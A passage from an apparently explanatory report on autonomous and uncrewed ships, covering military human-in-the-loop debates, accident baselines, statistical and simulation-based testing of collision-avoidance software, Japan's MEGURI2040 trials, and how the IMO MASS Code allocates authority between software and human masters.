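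Neither the US nor China has explained how it would monitor compliance or which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A drone boat firing on a single speedboat might not count as major, but in a crowded strait it could set off a much larger incident.

### The case from speed and jamming

In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

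The concern about speed is justified, because a boat at 40 knots covers a nautical mile in 90 seconds, while the shore operator in the earlier example needed 135 seconds to respond to an alert. If the boat's intentions become clear only when it is a nautical mile away, approval from shore comes too late.

Jamming makes it hard to decide whether a patrol boat should need live approval to fire. If it always does, an enemy can stop it from firing by cutting its link. If it may fire without approval whenever the link is down, an enemy can jam it near a fishing fleet and hope that it makes a mistake. US Senator Gallego (2026) warned of a similar danger in a letter to the Pentagon, writing that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents and so deprive the United States of access to foreign bases.

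A commander can partly avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance. The order might allow force only against a certain kind of target, in a closed area and for the next two hours. This is still human judgement, but it depends on predicting who will be there. That prediction may be reliable in a closed naval area, but not in a strait full of merchant ships and fishing boats.

An uncrewed boat also has less need to fire quickly in its own defence, because waiting doesn't endanger a crew of its own. It can retreat, or its owner can accept its loss. When the boat is protecting a crewed ship, the need for speed is a much stronger argument for automating the decision to fire.

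### The case for human judgement

Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Better cameras and software may help distinguish targets from civilians. But deciding whether the harm would be excessive involves weighing lives against an advantage that depends on the commander's plans, and sensors don't measure either of these.

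The crew of a disabled boat may raise their arms at the last moment, to surrender or to ask for help, and the law protects them in both cases. After a fight, the parties must take all possible measures to search for and collect the shipwrecked. An uncrewed boat that has just sunk another may be the only vessel nearby and have no way to lift anyone out of the water. Whoever authorises force should therefore arrange for rescue beforehand.

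People also make fatal mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing. A person who has to approve an attack in seconds, using a picture that software has assembled, may add little protection.

The case for human approval therefore can't depend on people always being more accurate than software. Responsibility is a stronger argument, because a commander can be held to account for judging that the harm was acceptable, and a program cannot. This accountability is meaningful only if the commander has enough time and information to refuse approval.

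### Defensive fire and mine clearance

For decades, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect, track and fire at incoming missiles. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop it. This is the best case for letting software fire, because there are only seconds to respond, the crew's lives are at risk and a missile has nobody aboard. The American directive accordingly exempts supervised systems from its senior-level review when they defend crewed ships against urgent or overwhelming attacks. The 2023 version extends the exemption to defending uncrewed vessels. Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people.

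The area around a ship must be clear before its crew releases an automatic gun to fire. During an exercise in 1996, the automatic gun of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early, so the human decision to release the gun needed the most care.

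Drone boats weaken the case for automatic defence because they can look like ordinary speedboats, which may have people in them. An exemption for objects is useful only if the system can tell that the boat is empty, which is difficult at a distance or at night. Software could aim the defences and recommend when to fire, while an officer on the crewed ship makes the decision without needing a satellite link.

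Mine clearance usually leaves more time for a person to decide. An uncrewed vehicle can search the seabed with sonar and pick out objects that resemble mines. A person can examine close-up pictures before approving a charge to destroy one, since the object might be a pipeline fitting or part of a wreck, and a diver might be nearby. Most mines stay where they are, so an hour's delay for approval does little harm unless ships are waiting.

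The more dangerous decision is declaring the route clear afterwards. Suppose a lane contains ten mines and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A second, independent search would raise it to about 97.5%, but in practice both searches may miss a mine buried in mud.

By May 2026, more than 1,500 ships and about 20,000 seafarers were stranded around Hormuz, creating strong pressure to reopen the route. IMO demanded that Iran remove any mines it had laid. Software can use the search records to estimate the remaining risk from mines. A named officer should decide whether that risk is low enough for the first ship to go through, and the ship's master should see the estimate before agreeing to sail.

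## Testing whether a function is safe enough to hand over

Under the MASS Code, a ship with automated functions has to offer the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The Code gives no accident rate for that level. The company applying for approval has to agree with the flag state's authority on the criteria and on a plan for assessing the ship against them.

### How safe a conventional ship is

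Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* counts incidents in 2025 on ships over 100 gross tonnage. The rates below use an assumed world fleet of about 110,000 such ships.

| Event | Number in 2025 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported incident | 2,818 | One in 39 ship-years |
| Machinery damage or failure | 1,505 | One in 73 ship-years |
| Collision | 260 | One in 420 ship-years |
| Total loss | 43 | One in 2,600 ship-years |

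These figures are rough. A collision usually involves two ships, so the collision rate per ship nearly doubles if 260 is the number of collisions rather than ships. Totals also vary by source. EU member states alone reported 2,659 casualties and incidents in 2024, according to IIMS's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025 report published by EMSA*, while Allianz counted 3,353 worldwide.

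The average also changes over time. DNV's *Shipowners And Operators Urged to Address Evolving Safety Risks* (2025) reports that incidents rose by 42% between 2018 and 2024 while the fleet grew by 10%, so incidents per ship rose by about 29%. An autonomous ship that matched the 2024 average would therefore still have many more incidents than the average ship in 2018. Ships over 20 years old account for more than half of all incidents, so the fairest comparison for a new autonomous ship is a new crewed ship on the same route.

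The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances Japan's main autonomous-ship programme, expects crewless ships to improve safety because human error accounts for about 80% of marine accidents. But that figure leaves out the accidents that people prevent, such as when an officer notices a faulty radar picture and turns in time.

Crews often don't record such near misses, so there is no good baseline for them. An autonomous ship has to log enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions, so it could appear to have more near misses than a crewed ship only because it records them all. It would be fairer to measure passing distances for both kinds of ship from the same AIS tracks, although this would leave out small boats without transmitters.

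### How many clean ship-years are enough

If collisions happen independently at a steady rate of λ per ship-year, the chance of having none in T ship-years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T, or about 3/T

To show that its collision rate is below one in 500 ship-years, slightly better than the average in the table, a fleet therefore needs 3 × 500 = 1,500 ship-years without a collision. That would take 100 ships 15 years and four ships 375 years. Any collision increases the number of ship-years needed.

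| Collisions in the record | 95% upper bound | Ship-years needed for one in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 2,370 |
| 2 | 6.3/T | 3,150 |

Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. If its true rate is one collision per 1,000 ship-years, half the maximum allowed, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 ship-years without a collision. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one collision per 14,000 ship-years.

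A collision-free record with a crew on the bridge is also weak evidence of how safe the software is alone, because the officers may have prevented collisions. Showing that the total-loss rate matches the average would take even longer, about 7,700 ship-years without a total loss.

Counting something that happens often is more practical. A company might set a minimum passing distance and count the encounters in which its software fails to keep it. After 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000 encounters. The difficult step is then working out how many such failures would end in a collision, which requires data on how often the other vessel, or luck, prevents one.

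### What a software update does to the record

Suppose 100 ships receive a new version of their collision-avoidance software every three months. Each version runs for 25 ship-years, so a record with no collisions shows only that the version's collision rate is below about one per eight ship-years.

It would be too strict to discard the whole record after an update that changed only the colours on a display, and too lenient to keep it after one that changed when the ship turns. A retrained neural network is the hardest case, because retraining can change its behaviour in any encounter, including those it used to handle well.

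Under the Code, the company should re-evaluate its concept of operations after any software change. This document describes the ship and how people and software will run it. If the concept changes, the company should also repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. An update that may affect the stability, security or compatibility of the software can require an additional survey. IMO does not specify how much of the old version's operating record still counts. In practice, the evidence for a new version has to come mostly from simulation, because engineers can repeat those tests in days.

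### Generating and scoring encounters

A simulated encounter needs a starting position, course and speed for every vessel, along with the weather and the behaviour of the other ships. Engineers can write the encounters by hand, take them from recorded traffic or sample them at random.

Testing every combination of starting conditions soon becomes impractical. An encounter with two other ships has eight starting values, because each ship has two position coordinates, a course and a speed. Ten settings for each value give 100 million encounters, which would take more than three years to simulate at one second each. Adding ten wind speeds and ten wind directions raises this to about 317 years.

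The computer also needs a way to score each run. Many researchers write the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. Take two requirements for a give-way ship:

- It must always stay at least 0.5 nautical miles from the other vessel.
- Within two minutes of detecting the risk, it must at some point have changed course by at least 30 degrees.

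Each requirement gets a score, positive if the ship met it and negative if it did not. A requirement that must always hold is scored at its worst moment, and one that must hold at some point is scored at its best. If the ships pass 0.8 miles apart, the distance score is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If the ship has turned only 24 degrees after two minutes, the turn score is (24 − 30)/30 = −0.2. The ship must meet both requirements, so its overall score is the lower one, −0.2. It fails because its turn was too small for the other crew to notice easily, even though it passed at a safe distance.

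A score is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it shows how close a successful run came to failing. A search program can then use the scores to look for encounters that score lower.

### Searching for the worst cases

Torben and colleagues introduced an influential method of this kind in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022). It maps possible encounters with a Gaussian process, the same statistical model that ocean vehicles use to map chlorophyll. After each simulation, the model estimates the score of every untried encounter and how uncertain that estimate is.

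Suppose one encounter has an estimated score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimated score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has about a 0.1% chance of a negative score and the second about 11%, so the second is the better one to simulate next, despite its higher estimate. The search stops when it finds a failure or when the model gives a high enough probability that none remains in the range under test.

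That confidence depends on the assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. Collision-avoidance software can break this assumption. If it turns the vessel to starboard for a ship 10 degrees off the bow but holds course for one at 11 degrees, the score may drop suddenly between two tests that both went well.

Later work has extended the search. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) searches for routes that make a vessel's software adapt its behaviour. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses violations of the traffic rules to train the planner. This is a sensible use of failures, but engineers then need new encounters for the final test because the planner has already trained on the old ones.

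In November 2026, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* described a neural network that learns to cause collisions. It steers two other ships towards the ship under test and can give each up to five new waypoints. The reward favours interception but penalises abrupt course changes, to keep the tracks plausible. The network works without the code of the software under test, which helps when a supplier keeps that code secret.

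After training, the network caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. This is not the software's failure rate at sea, where other ships rarely try to cause a collision. The team also trained and scored the network on the same 100 situations. Before blaming the software, a tester has to check whether a competent officer could have avoided each collision.

Finding no collision in the rest of the 100 situations does not prove safety either. In some, the attacking ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target. In another, the main network found no collision, but a network trained by a different method found one by turning more sharply, even though it found fewer collisions overall. A tester should therefore use more than one search method.

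The same experiment shows that rerunning an old test can make updated software look safer than it is. The team changed the collision-avoidance software so that it turned to port instead of starboard, normally the wrong way for a give-way ship in a crossing. The old network then caused only 19 collisions in 100, but after further training against both versions, it caused 55. Its old attacks did not exploit the changed behaviour, so it had to learn new ones.

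### What simulation cannot show

In computer science, "verification" often means proving that a system meets a requirement in every possible case. The MASS Code uses the word for testing and evaluation against technical requirements at a given stage of development. A ship can therefore pass verification under the Code without anyone having proved that its software is always safe.

The rule of three applies to simulations too. Three million independent runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million, but only for the mix of traffic in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of encounter that makes up 1% of real ones, such as meeting a tug with a long, unlit tow, and the software fails in one in 1,000 of these encounters. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the bound, and more runs of the same simulator would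 not reveal it.

Simulators also often give the software cleaner information than it would have at sea. If every vessel appears at its true position, the test doesn't measure the lookout's errors. Testers can add noise, lost targets and delays, but they need recordings from real ships to make these errors realistic.

*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) argues that simulation has to be combined with formal evidence. In contract-based design, each part of a system comes with a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. For example, the lookout might guarantee position errors below 50 metres in visibility above two miles, and the planner might guarantee a safe passing distance as long as errors stay below 50 metres. Engineers can check by logic that the guarantees fit together, then use simulation to look for cases where a part fails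 to meet its guarantee. The assumptions are still the weak point, because no proof can show that visibility at sea will stay above two miles.

Engineers can also fill part of the gap between simulation and the open sea by testing a scale model in a basin, where waves and actuators are real, and by checking whether the ship is following the navigation rules as it sails. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) gives examples of both, including a monitor that predicts whether a vessel is about to break a rule and allows for errors in the mathematical model of the ship. That monitor has so far run only in simulation.

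### MEGURI2040, from trials to regular service

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme has put more cargo ships with autonomous navigation into service than any other effort described here. The Nippon Foundation launched it in 2020 and wants half of Japan's coastal fleet to be crewless by 2040. Its first stage ended with voyages by six vessels between January and March 2022. A dash in the table means no figure seems to be public.

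| | Distance | Time | Share under software | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container ship Suzaku, 2022 | 790 km, out and back | About 20 hours each way | 97.4% out, 99.7% back | A few |
| Ferry Sunflower Shiretoko, 2022 | About 750 km | More than 18 hours | – | – |
| Four ships in service, 2026 | – | – | – | – |

The 95-metre Suzaku sailed from Tokyo Bay, which about 500 ships cross every day, to the waters off Matsusaka and back. It made 107 avoiding manoeuvres on the outbound trip, about one every 11 minutes. The percentages are the share of time that its automatic collision-avoidance system was active.

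The Nippon Foundation (2026) gives the ferry's distance from Tomakomai to Oarai as roughly 750 kilometres, while Haynes Boone's *Autonomous vessels recent developments* gives 780. Haynes Boone also lists the container ship Mikage, which used drones to help with mooring during a trial in January 2022.

In the second stage, four ships went into commercial service with autonomous navigation:

- Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry for up to 500 passengers in the Seto Inland Sea.
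- Genbu, a new 135-metre container ship between Kobe and Tokyo.
- Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 174-metre cargo ship on a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres between Hitachi and Kushiro, a route with many fishing boats and thick fog.
- Mikage, now on a regular route between Kobe and Nagoya.

The Foundation describes the ships' autonomy as equivalent to Level 4, a term borrowed from self-driving cars. A ship at this level can make a fully automated voyage, but only in designated waters. In one case, according to Weathernews, those waters lie between Kobe and Nagoya. Two shore centres, one in a trailer that can be moved after a disaster, can support several ships at once.

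This is strong evidence that the technology can work on ordinary commercial routes, but not yet evidence of a low accident rate. Even if the four ships had completed four ship-years without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate would be 0.75 per ship-year, or one every 16 months. The Foundation hopes that the programme's data will help shape the binding version of the MASS Code. For that, the data should include the hours under software control, the number of encounters and every time a person took over.

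### What a high percentage can hide

The Suzaku's 97.4% leaves about 31 minutes of a 20-hour trip under crew control. Suppose only one hour of the trip was difficult, in the densest traffic, and all 31 minutes fell within it. The software would then have handled less than half of the difficult hour. If instead the crew took over in an empty stretch to test a switch, those minutes would hardly matter, but the percentage would be the same.

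A longer open-water leg would raise the percentage without any improvement in the software. Adding 20 quiet hours under software control to the same outbound trip would have raised it from 97.4% to 98.7%.

A better measure is the share of encounters the software completed without help, with separate figures for open water, narrow channels, night and fog. Even if the Suzaku's software had needed no help in any of its 107 outbound manoeuvres, its failure rate could still be as high as 2.8% per manoeuvre. At one manoeuvre every 11 minutes, that rate would mean an average of one failure in less than seven hours.

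Counts of interventions can also mislead, because a nervous officer takes over sooner than a relaxed one. After each takeover, engineers can replay the encounter in a simulator to see what the software would have done. The officer was being cautious if the ship would have passed safely, but the takeover should be recorded as a software failure if the ship would have come too close, even though the officer prevented it.

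### An empty bridge in the open ocean

Low-risk ocean passages may be the best place to start removing people from the bridge. In June 2026, the Korean company Polaris Shipping joined a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge", which would leave the bridge empty during such passages. The ship in the study is a 325,000-tonne ore carrier that spends much of its time far from traffic.

The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a study of when a ship's bridge can be left empty. Polaris will use the ship's operating data and crews' response times to decide when the bridge needs a crew. Avikus, which makes the navigation software, will define the technical requirements. Its parent, HD Hyundai, will handle changes to the ship, and the American classification society ABS will assess safety and compliance with the rules. The partners have only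 announced the study's launch, so there are no trial results yet.

The idea resembles the unattended engine room, in that officers stay on board, on call, rather than working ashore. The main risk is meeting an unexpected vessel. Some of the masters in the survey described earlier said they would need up to ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. At 14 knots, the ore carrier would travel 2.3 nautical miles in that time, before beginning a slow turn. The software must therefore either detect small craft well beyond that distance or start the manoeuvre itself.

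Evidence also accumulates slowly in quiet water. If a ship has one encounter that needs action every two days, it would take more than 16 years of ocean sailing to reach 3,000. Even then, those encounters would provide little evidence of how the function performs on a port approach. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. That is plausible, because the partners can restrict it to narrow conditions and still save many hours of watchkeeping.

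### Approval steps and provisional certificates

The Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. The concept of operations is the basis for each of them.

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations and first risk assessment |
| Preliminary design approval | Design documents, and a plan for verification and validation that the authority accepts |
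| Testing | Simulation results, tests of individual systems, full-scale trials |
| Final approval | Complete inspection and test of the ship's functions and its links to any ROC |
| Operation | Regular surveys, including checks of operating records |

A new ship has no operating record before it sails, so the authority can issue provisional certificates to the ship and its ROC. The company first has to test the individual systems, submit any simulation results, and update the design documents to match. The authority then sets the area and period for the trials.

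During these trials, the ship should have extra layers of protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, officers could staff a bridge that will later be empty. This precaution is right, but the trial then tests a safer arrangement than the one the company wants approved, so the company has to show separately what would have happened without those officers. Remote operators should also take part in realistic tests before final certification.

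The Code's approval chapter sets no minimum number of trial hours or encounters. This flexibility suits a wide range of ships, but two flag states could require very different amounts of evidence for the same ship. A published minimum number of encounters and range of conditions for each function would make their decisions easier to compare.

### What a class notation adds

A class notation is an entry in a ship's records showing that the ship meets a classification society's rules for a particular feature. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2022) gives the example AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2), which means autonomous navigation under periodic supervision by operators on board and ashore. The ship's records also list each function and how serious its failure would be.

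The ABS requirements cover tests of each component, tests of the connected systems before installation, and final tests on board, with separate rules for simulation. To keep the notation, the owner has to maintain the systems, pass later surveys and keep records of hardware and software changes on board. ABS considers fully autonomous, crewless ships case by case, so the notation alone does not allow a ship to operate without a crew.

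Type approval covers only the product. DNV has type-approved Avikus's navigation support system, but that approval does not establish whether a particular ship, with its own radar, rudder and crew, can use the system safely on a particular route.

Japan approved its four ships before the MASS Code took effect, using national safety standards and inspection methods from 2024. ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, certified Genbu on 26 January 2026 after demonstration voyages, and the transport ministry approved it within days (The Nippon Foundation, 2026). Genbu started autonomous commercial service on 30 January (The Nippon Foundation, *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships*, 2026). ClassNK certified Hokuren Maru No. 2 on 27 January, and the ship passed the ministry's inspection on 9 February, according to Sea and Job.

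ClassNK also gave Genbu the notation AUTO-Nav2(All), which identifies a ship with an autonomous navigation system that the society has approved. Marine Link's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) calls it a first for medium- to long-distance coastal routes. The Foundation describes the ship's voyages as fully autonomous, while Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* calls them semi-autonomous, with a crew monitoring the system's performance. The second description is more useful for judging the evidence, because every trouble-free voyage so far was the result of the software and crew working together.

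## Criteria for keeping a human in the loop, with a worked allocation

Tests can show how often a function fails, but the company still has to decide who acts and who is responsible for the result. Six questions cover most of what matters in that decision.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the response deadline longer than the operator response time? | Software has to act first |
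| Can the system detect that it has left its operational design domain (ODD)? | A person has to watch continuously |
| Can someone undo an error before it does serious harm? | The function needs independent safeguards |
| Can designers specify the task well enough to test it? | A person has to decide, in advance if time is short |
| Would a person do better with the information available? | Asking for approval only adds delay |
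| Does the law let software do it? | A person has to do it |

The response deadline runs from the moment the need for action becomes detectable until it is too late to act. The operator response time is the longest time a human needs to notice, understand and act, including communication link delays.

### Comparing the deadline with the operator

Rødseth turned the first question into a design rule, in a 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. Under what Rødseth called constrained autonomy, designers set limits on what the software may handle. When a situation exceeds them, the system alerts an operator, who has a fixed maximum time T to respond. If the operator does nothing, the ship enters a fallback state by itself. For every situation s that the software can hand over, the design has to satisfy

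L(s) > T

where L(s) is how long the ship stays safe without any action from the operator.

L also has to allow for the fallback. Suppose a ship can safely hold its course for six minutes after an alert and needs three minutes to slow down and get clear. T can then be at most three minutes. If T were four minutes, the fallback would finish a minute too late, even though T is less than six.

The rule lets operators leave the controls because they know how much warning they will get. Rødseth argued that equally capable software without defined limits saves little staff time, because the operator has to keep judging how long it is safe to look away. Defined limits also make testing easier, since designers can leave the rarest encounters to a person and test the software on the rest.

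The drawback is that the operator then has to handle the hardest cases, at long intervals and with little practice. Rødseth expected constrained autonomy to reduce these human-factors problems but acknowledged that the team had not tested this. It was also unclear how easily designers could set these limits. They might base the limits on weather and object size for a lookout, and on the number and distance of other ships for collision avoidance. The MASS Code's template for describing a ship has an example of a traffic limit, a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

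### Failures that raise no alarm

An operator on call can help only if the system raises an alert. Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) examined what happens when no alert comes in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, known as SAFEMASS, for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). They imagined three identical crewless container ships, each 80 metres long, sailing between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark. One bridge operator and one engine operator ashore looked after all three.

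Experts at a two-day workshop produced a log of 50 entries on what could go wrong. Øie and colleagues used 45 of them to build a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The accident at the top was a failure to avoid a collision, and five branches led to it:

- The ship fails to detect an object.
- It classifies the object wrongly or misjudges the situation.
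- It plans the wrong action.
- It fails to carry out the planned action.
- The shore centre can no longer supervise.

In the first four branches, the operator also fails to correct the software, either because they do not notice the failure or because they notice it but cannot fix it. The fifth branch covers power cuts, lost links, frozen software and unattended desks. Øie and colleagues thought an operator was far more likely to leave for an ordinary break than both operators were to have to evacuate.

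The other five entries concerned emergencies on a ship with nobody aboard. An operator ashore may be unable to tell how badly a grounding has damaged the ship, or whether the ship has hit a kayaker who needs rescuing.

A major concern was silent failure, in which the software misses an object and cannot detect the miss. No alarm sounds, and the operator is dividing their attention among three ships. Øie and colleagues had too little data to estimate probabilities, but assumed figures show why silent failures matter. Suppose the software fails in 100 of 100,000 encounters and raises an alarm in half of those failures. The operator corrects 90% of the failures with an alarm and 20% of those without.

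| Arrangement | Uncorrected failures with an alarm | Uncorrected silent failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Operator corrects every failure with an alarm | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| System raises an alarm for 90 failures instead of 50 | 9 | 8 | 17 |

In this example, better self-detection prevents far more accidents than perfect responses to alarms. Software can easily detect that the wind is above its limit or that a camera has stopped. Detecting that a working camera has missed a kayak is much harder, and the best available check is to compare independent sensors, as Øie and colleagues recommended.

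Together, the first two questions leave four possibilities.

| | System can detect its limits | System cannot detect its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has time | Software acts, with an operator on call | An operator watches continuously |
| Operator has no time | Software acts and starts any fallback itself | Change the operation |

In the last case, neither the software nor the operator can make the function safe, so the vessel has to slow down, stay away from traffic or carry a crew.

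Øie and colleagues also suggested an emergency button that puts the whole fleet into a fallback state, and automatic fallbacks on the other ships when one has a critical event. Both measures free the operator to deal with one ship. But three ships stopping at once in busy water could create two new problems, so these measures are safe only if each ship has a suitable fallback wherever it is.

### Severity, judgement and human performance

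The severity of a possible failure is a better guide to how much evidence and how many independent safeguards a function needs than to whether a human should approve it. Requiring human approval for every function that could kill someone does not work for collision avoidance, because waiting for an operator who has too little time makes a collision more likely.

Whether an error can be reversed is a better guide to whether a decision needs human approval. If software chooses a poor route in the open ocean, someone can correct it an hour later. But if it floods an engine room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire while a technician is inside, nobody can undo the harm. A person should confirm that the room is empty before the software releases the gas, unless nobody is aboard.

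The company can test the fourth question, whether designers can specify the task, by giving the same situations to several experienced mariners. If they mostly agree on which actions are acceptable, designers can write those answers into a test. If they disagree, a person should make the choice. Øie and colleagues made a similar distinction for their imaginary ships, whose software could follow COLREG except where the rules rely on good seamanship without defining it. People can often make such judgements beforehand, for example by deciding how far the ship should stay from fishing boats.

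Whether a person would do better than the software is an empirical question. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and an operator who has to approve each one rejects 14 of the wrong proposals and 29 of the good ones. If a needless rejection in open water delays the ship by a few minutes, the approval step is worth having. In a close encounter, the same rejection could leave too little time to turn.

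An operator's information matters as much as their skill. A remote operator relies largely on the same sensor data as the software, so they may make the same mistake when an image is blurred. Human approval is most useful when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a radio conversation with the other ship or the knowledge that a regatta starts at noon.

### What the MASS Code reserves to the master

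IMO's MASS Code deals with the legal question mainly by making a human master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and in every mode of operation. The master must have the means to intervene, and several masters can take turns during a voyage.

Under the Code, the master should be on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would apply to survivors whom a crewless ship has rescued from the sea. IMO almost certainly did not intend this, since the Code's rescue chapter provides for survivors to communicate with the remote operations centre (ROC). The binding version of the Code should explicitly exempt rescued survivors from this rule.

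The Code also calls for an override that is simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls and able to give a person control immediately. If the override ran on the same computer as the navigation software, a computer crash could disable both. On a crewless ship, the override also depends on the link to shore, so it needs a communications route that does not fail along with the main one.

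The master has to check and approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the navigation system can use it. IMO does not require this approval for collision-avoidance manoeuvres, but it does require them to be timely, to be based on an assessment of the risk, and not to create another intolerable danger. This division fits the first criterion well, because a master usually has hours to check a route but minutes at best to check a turn.

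However, a turn to avoid a ship also departs from the route. The Code allows deviations within predefined limits, and the system should alert the master if conditions require a deviation from the plan. The most sensible reading is that software can turn and return to the route without approval, but needs approval before it adopts new waypoints. If it must exceed the limits to prevent a collision, it should turn and alert the master at the same time.

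All these arrangements go into a task allocation summary, which the flag state's authority approves and which accompanies the ship's certificate. The summary describes how people and systems divide tasks in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, in enough detail for the authority to judge the operators' workload. The authority also uses it to set manning levels. The Code does not require the summary to include response deadlines, but listing them next to the operator response times would reveal any task that the company has given to someone who cannot do it in time.

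### Whether anyone can "always" take over

Under the Code, the people managing a ship should always be able to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". For some functions this is impossible. When one of two generators trips, the control system has to disconnect equipment almost at once. On the 30-knot patrol boat described earlier, even an attentive operator ashore would act eight seconds too late. If "always" applied to every action, the Code would rule out automation that ships already use in unattended engine rooms.

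A workable reading is that operators must always be able to take over the function, but not every action already under way. They can stop the mission, change the mode or steer from then on. Another provision supports this reading by requiring software to let people take control within a time that minimises risk and disruption. For a function with a very short deadline, the software would therefore have to complete its manoeuvre or reach a fallback state before handing over. IMO could put this into the binding Code by requiring a stated takeover time for each function and software that keeps the ship safe until then.

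In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) pointed out that the draft Code defined an autonomous system as one that determines its actions without human intervention, yet required human oversight. Because of this contradiction, which remains in the adopted text, Friedman questioned whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice.

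The two provisions are compatible if "autonomous" describes how the system chooses an action and "oversight" describes who can stop it. But Friedman is right that the Code limits autonomy, because it does not permit the fully autonomous ship in Rødseth's classification, which has nobody in charge, aboard or ashore.

### Masters, crews and the law

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers. The crew's qualifications and numbers must also suit the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment. The article does not say the master must be aboard, so a qualified master ashore can arguably satisfy it. Having no crew is harder to justify. An owner could argue that a ship equipped to run without people needs none, but the rule could also be read as assuming a crew on board.

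IMO's safety committee cannot settle this alone, because a code cannot amend the convention. Friedman made a similar point about other parts of the law of the sea. For example, the convention describes pollution as a human act, so Friedman asked whether it covers pollution from an autonomous ship. It probably does, because the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, and people choose to operate the ship.

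Responsibility is harder to assign when software acts too fast for the master to stop it. According to the National Law Review, IMO's Legal Committee concluded that existing liability treaties can largely accommodate autonomous ships, but that concepts such as fault and negligence need to be reconsidered. The Comité Maritime International, an international association of maritime lawyers, has been studying how the master's traditional role would work on these ships.

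Suppose software turns a ship the wrong way and it hits a boat 20 seconds later. The master, who is ashore, would have needed two minutes to respond. The master was responsible for the ship but could hardly be called negligent for failing to stop the turn. It would be fairer to ask whether the master should have allowed that mode of operation in those waters, or agreed to supervise so many ships. Masters therefore need real power to refuse a mode of operation, and the Code preserves the principle of their overriding authority.

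Shipmasters have said little in this debate. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), repeats IMO's statement that the master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore, and adds no position of its own. The National Law Review reports that developers, operators and investors have long complained about the lack of clear international requirements. Developers do not necessarily want ships without people. Avikus's plan for an unmanned bridge, for example, keeps officers aboard.

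National rules can be stricter than the Code. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (1 June 2026) is non-binding guidance. According to the accident investigators' October report on the Lake Erie collision, the Coast Guard had drafted a circular and formal instruction but not published them. The guidance seems to be separate from those drafts.

The National Law Review summarises the instruction's main points. Operators of uncrewed vessels should notify the local Captain of the Port in advance, be ready to explain their control modes, emergency procedures and training, and have a statement of how the vessel will comply with COLREG, especially on lookout. Coast Guard officers may not set the crew of an inspected vessel below the legal minimum. The instruction expressly does not implement the MASS Code, so an American owner cannot rely on the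 Code alone to remove the crew from an inspected cargo ship.

### Applying RBAT to a survey boat

The risk-assessment methods the Code refers to include RBAT, the Risk-Based Assessment Tool that DNV developed for EMSA. It has five parts, shown here for an imaginary five-metre uncrewed boat. The boat surveys coastal waters at 4 knots and carries radar, AIS and cameras, while one operator ashore supervises it and checks the survey data. All the figures for this boat are illustrative.

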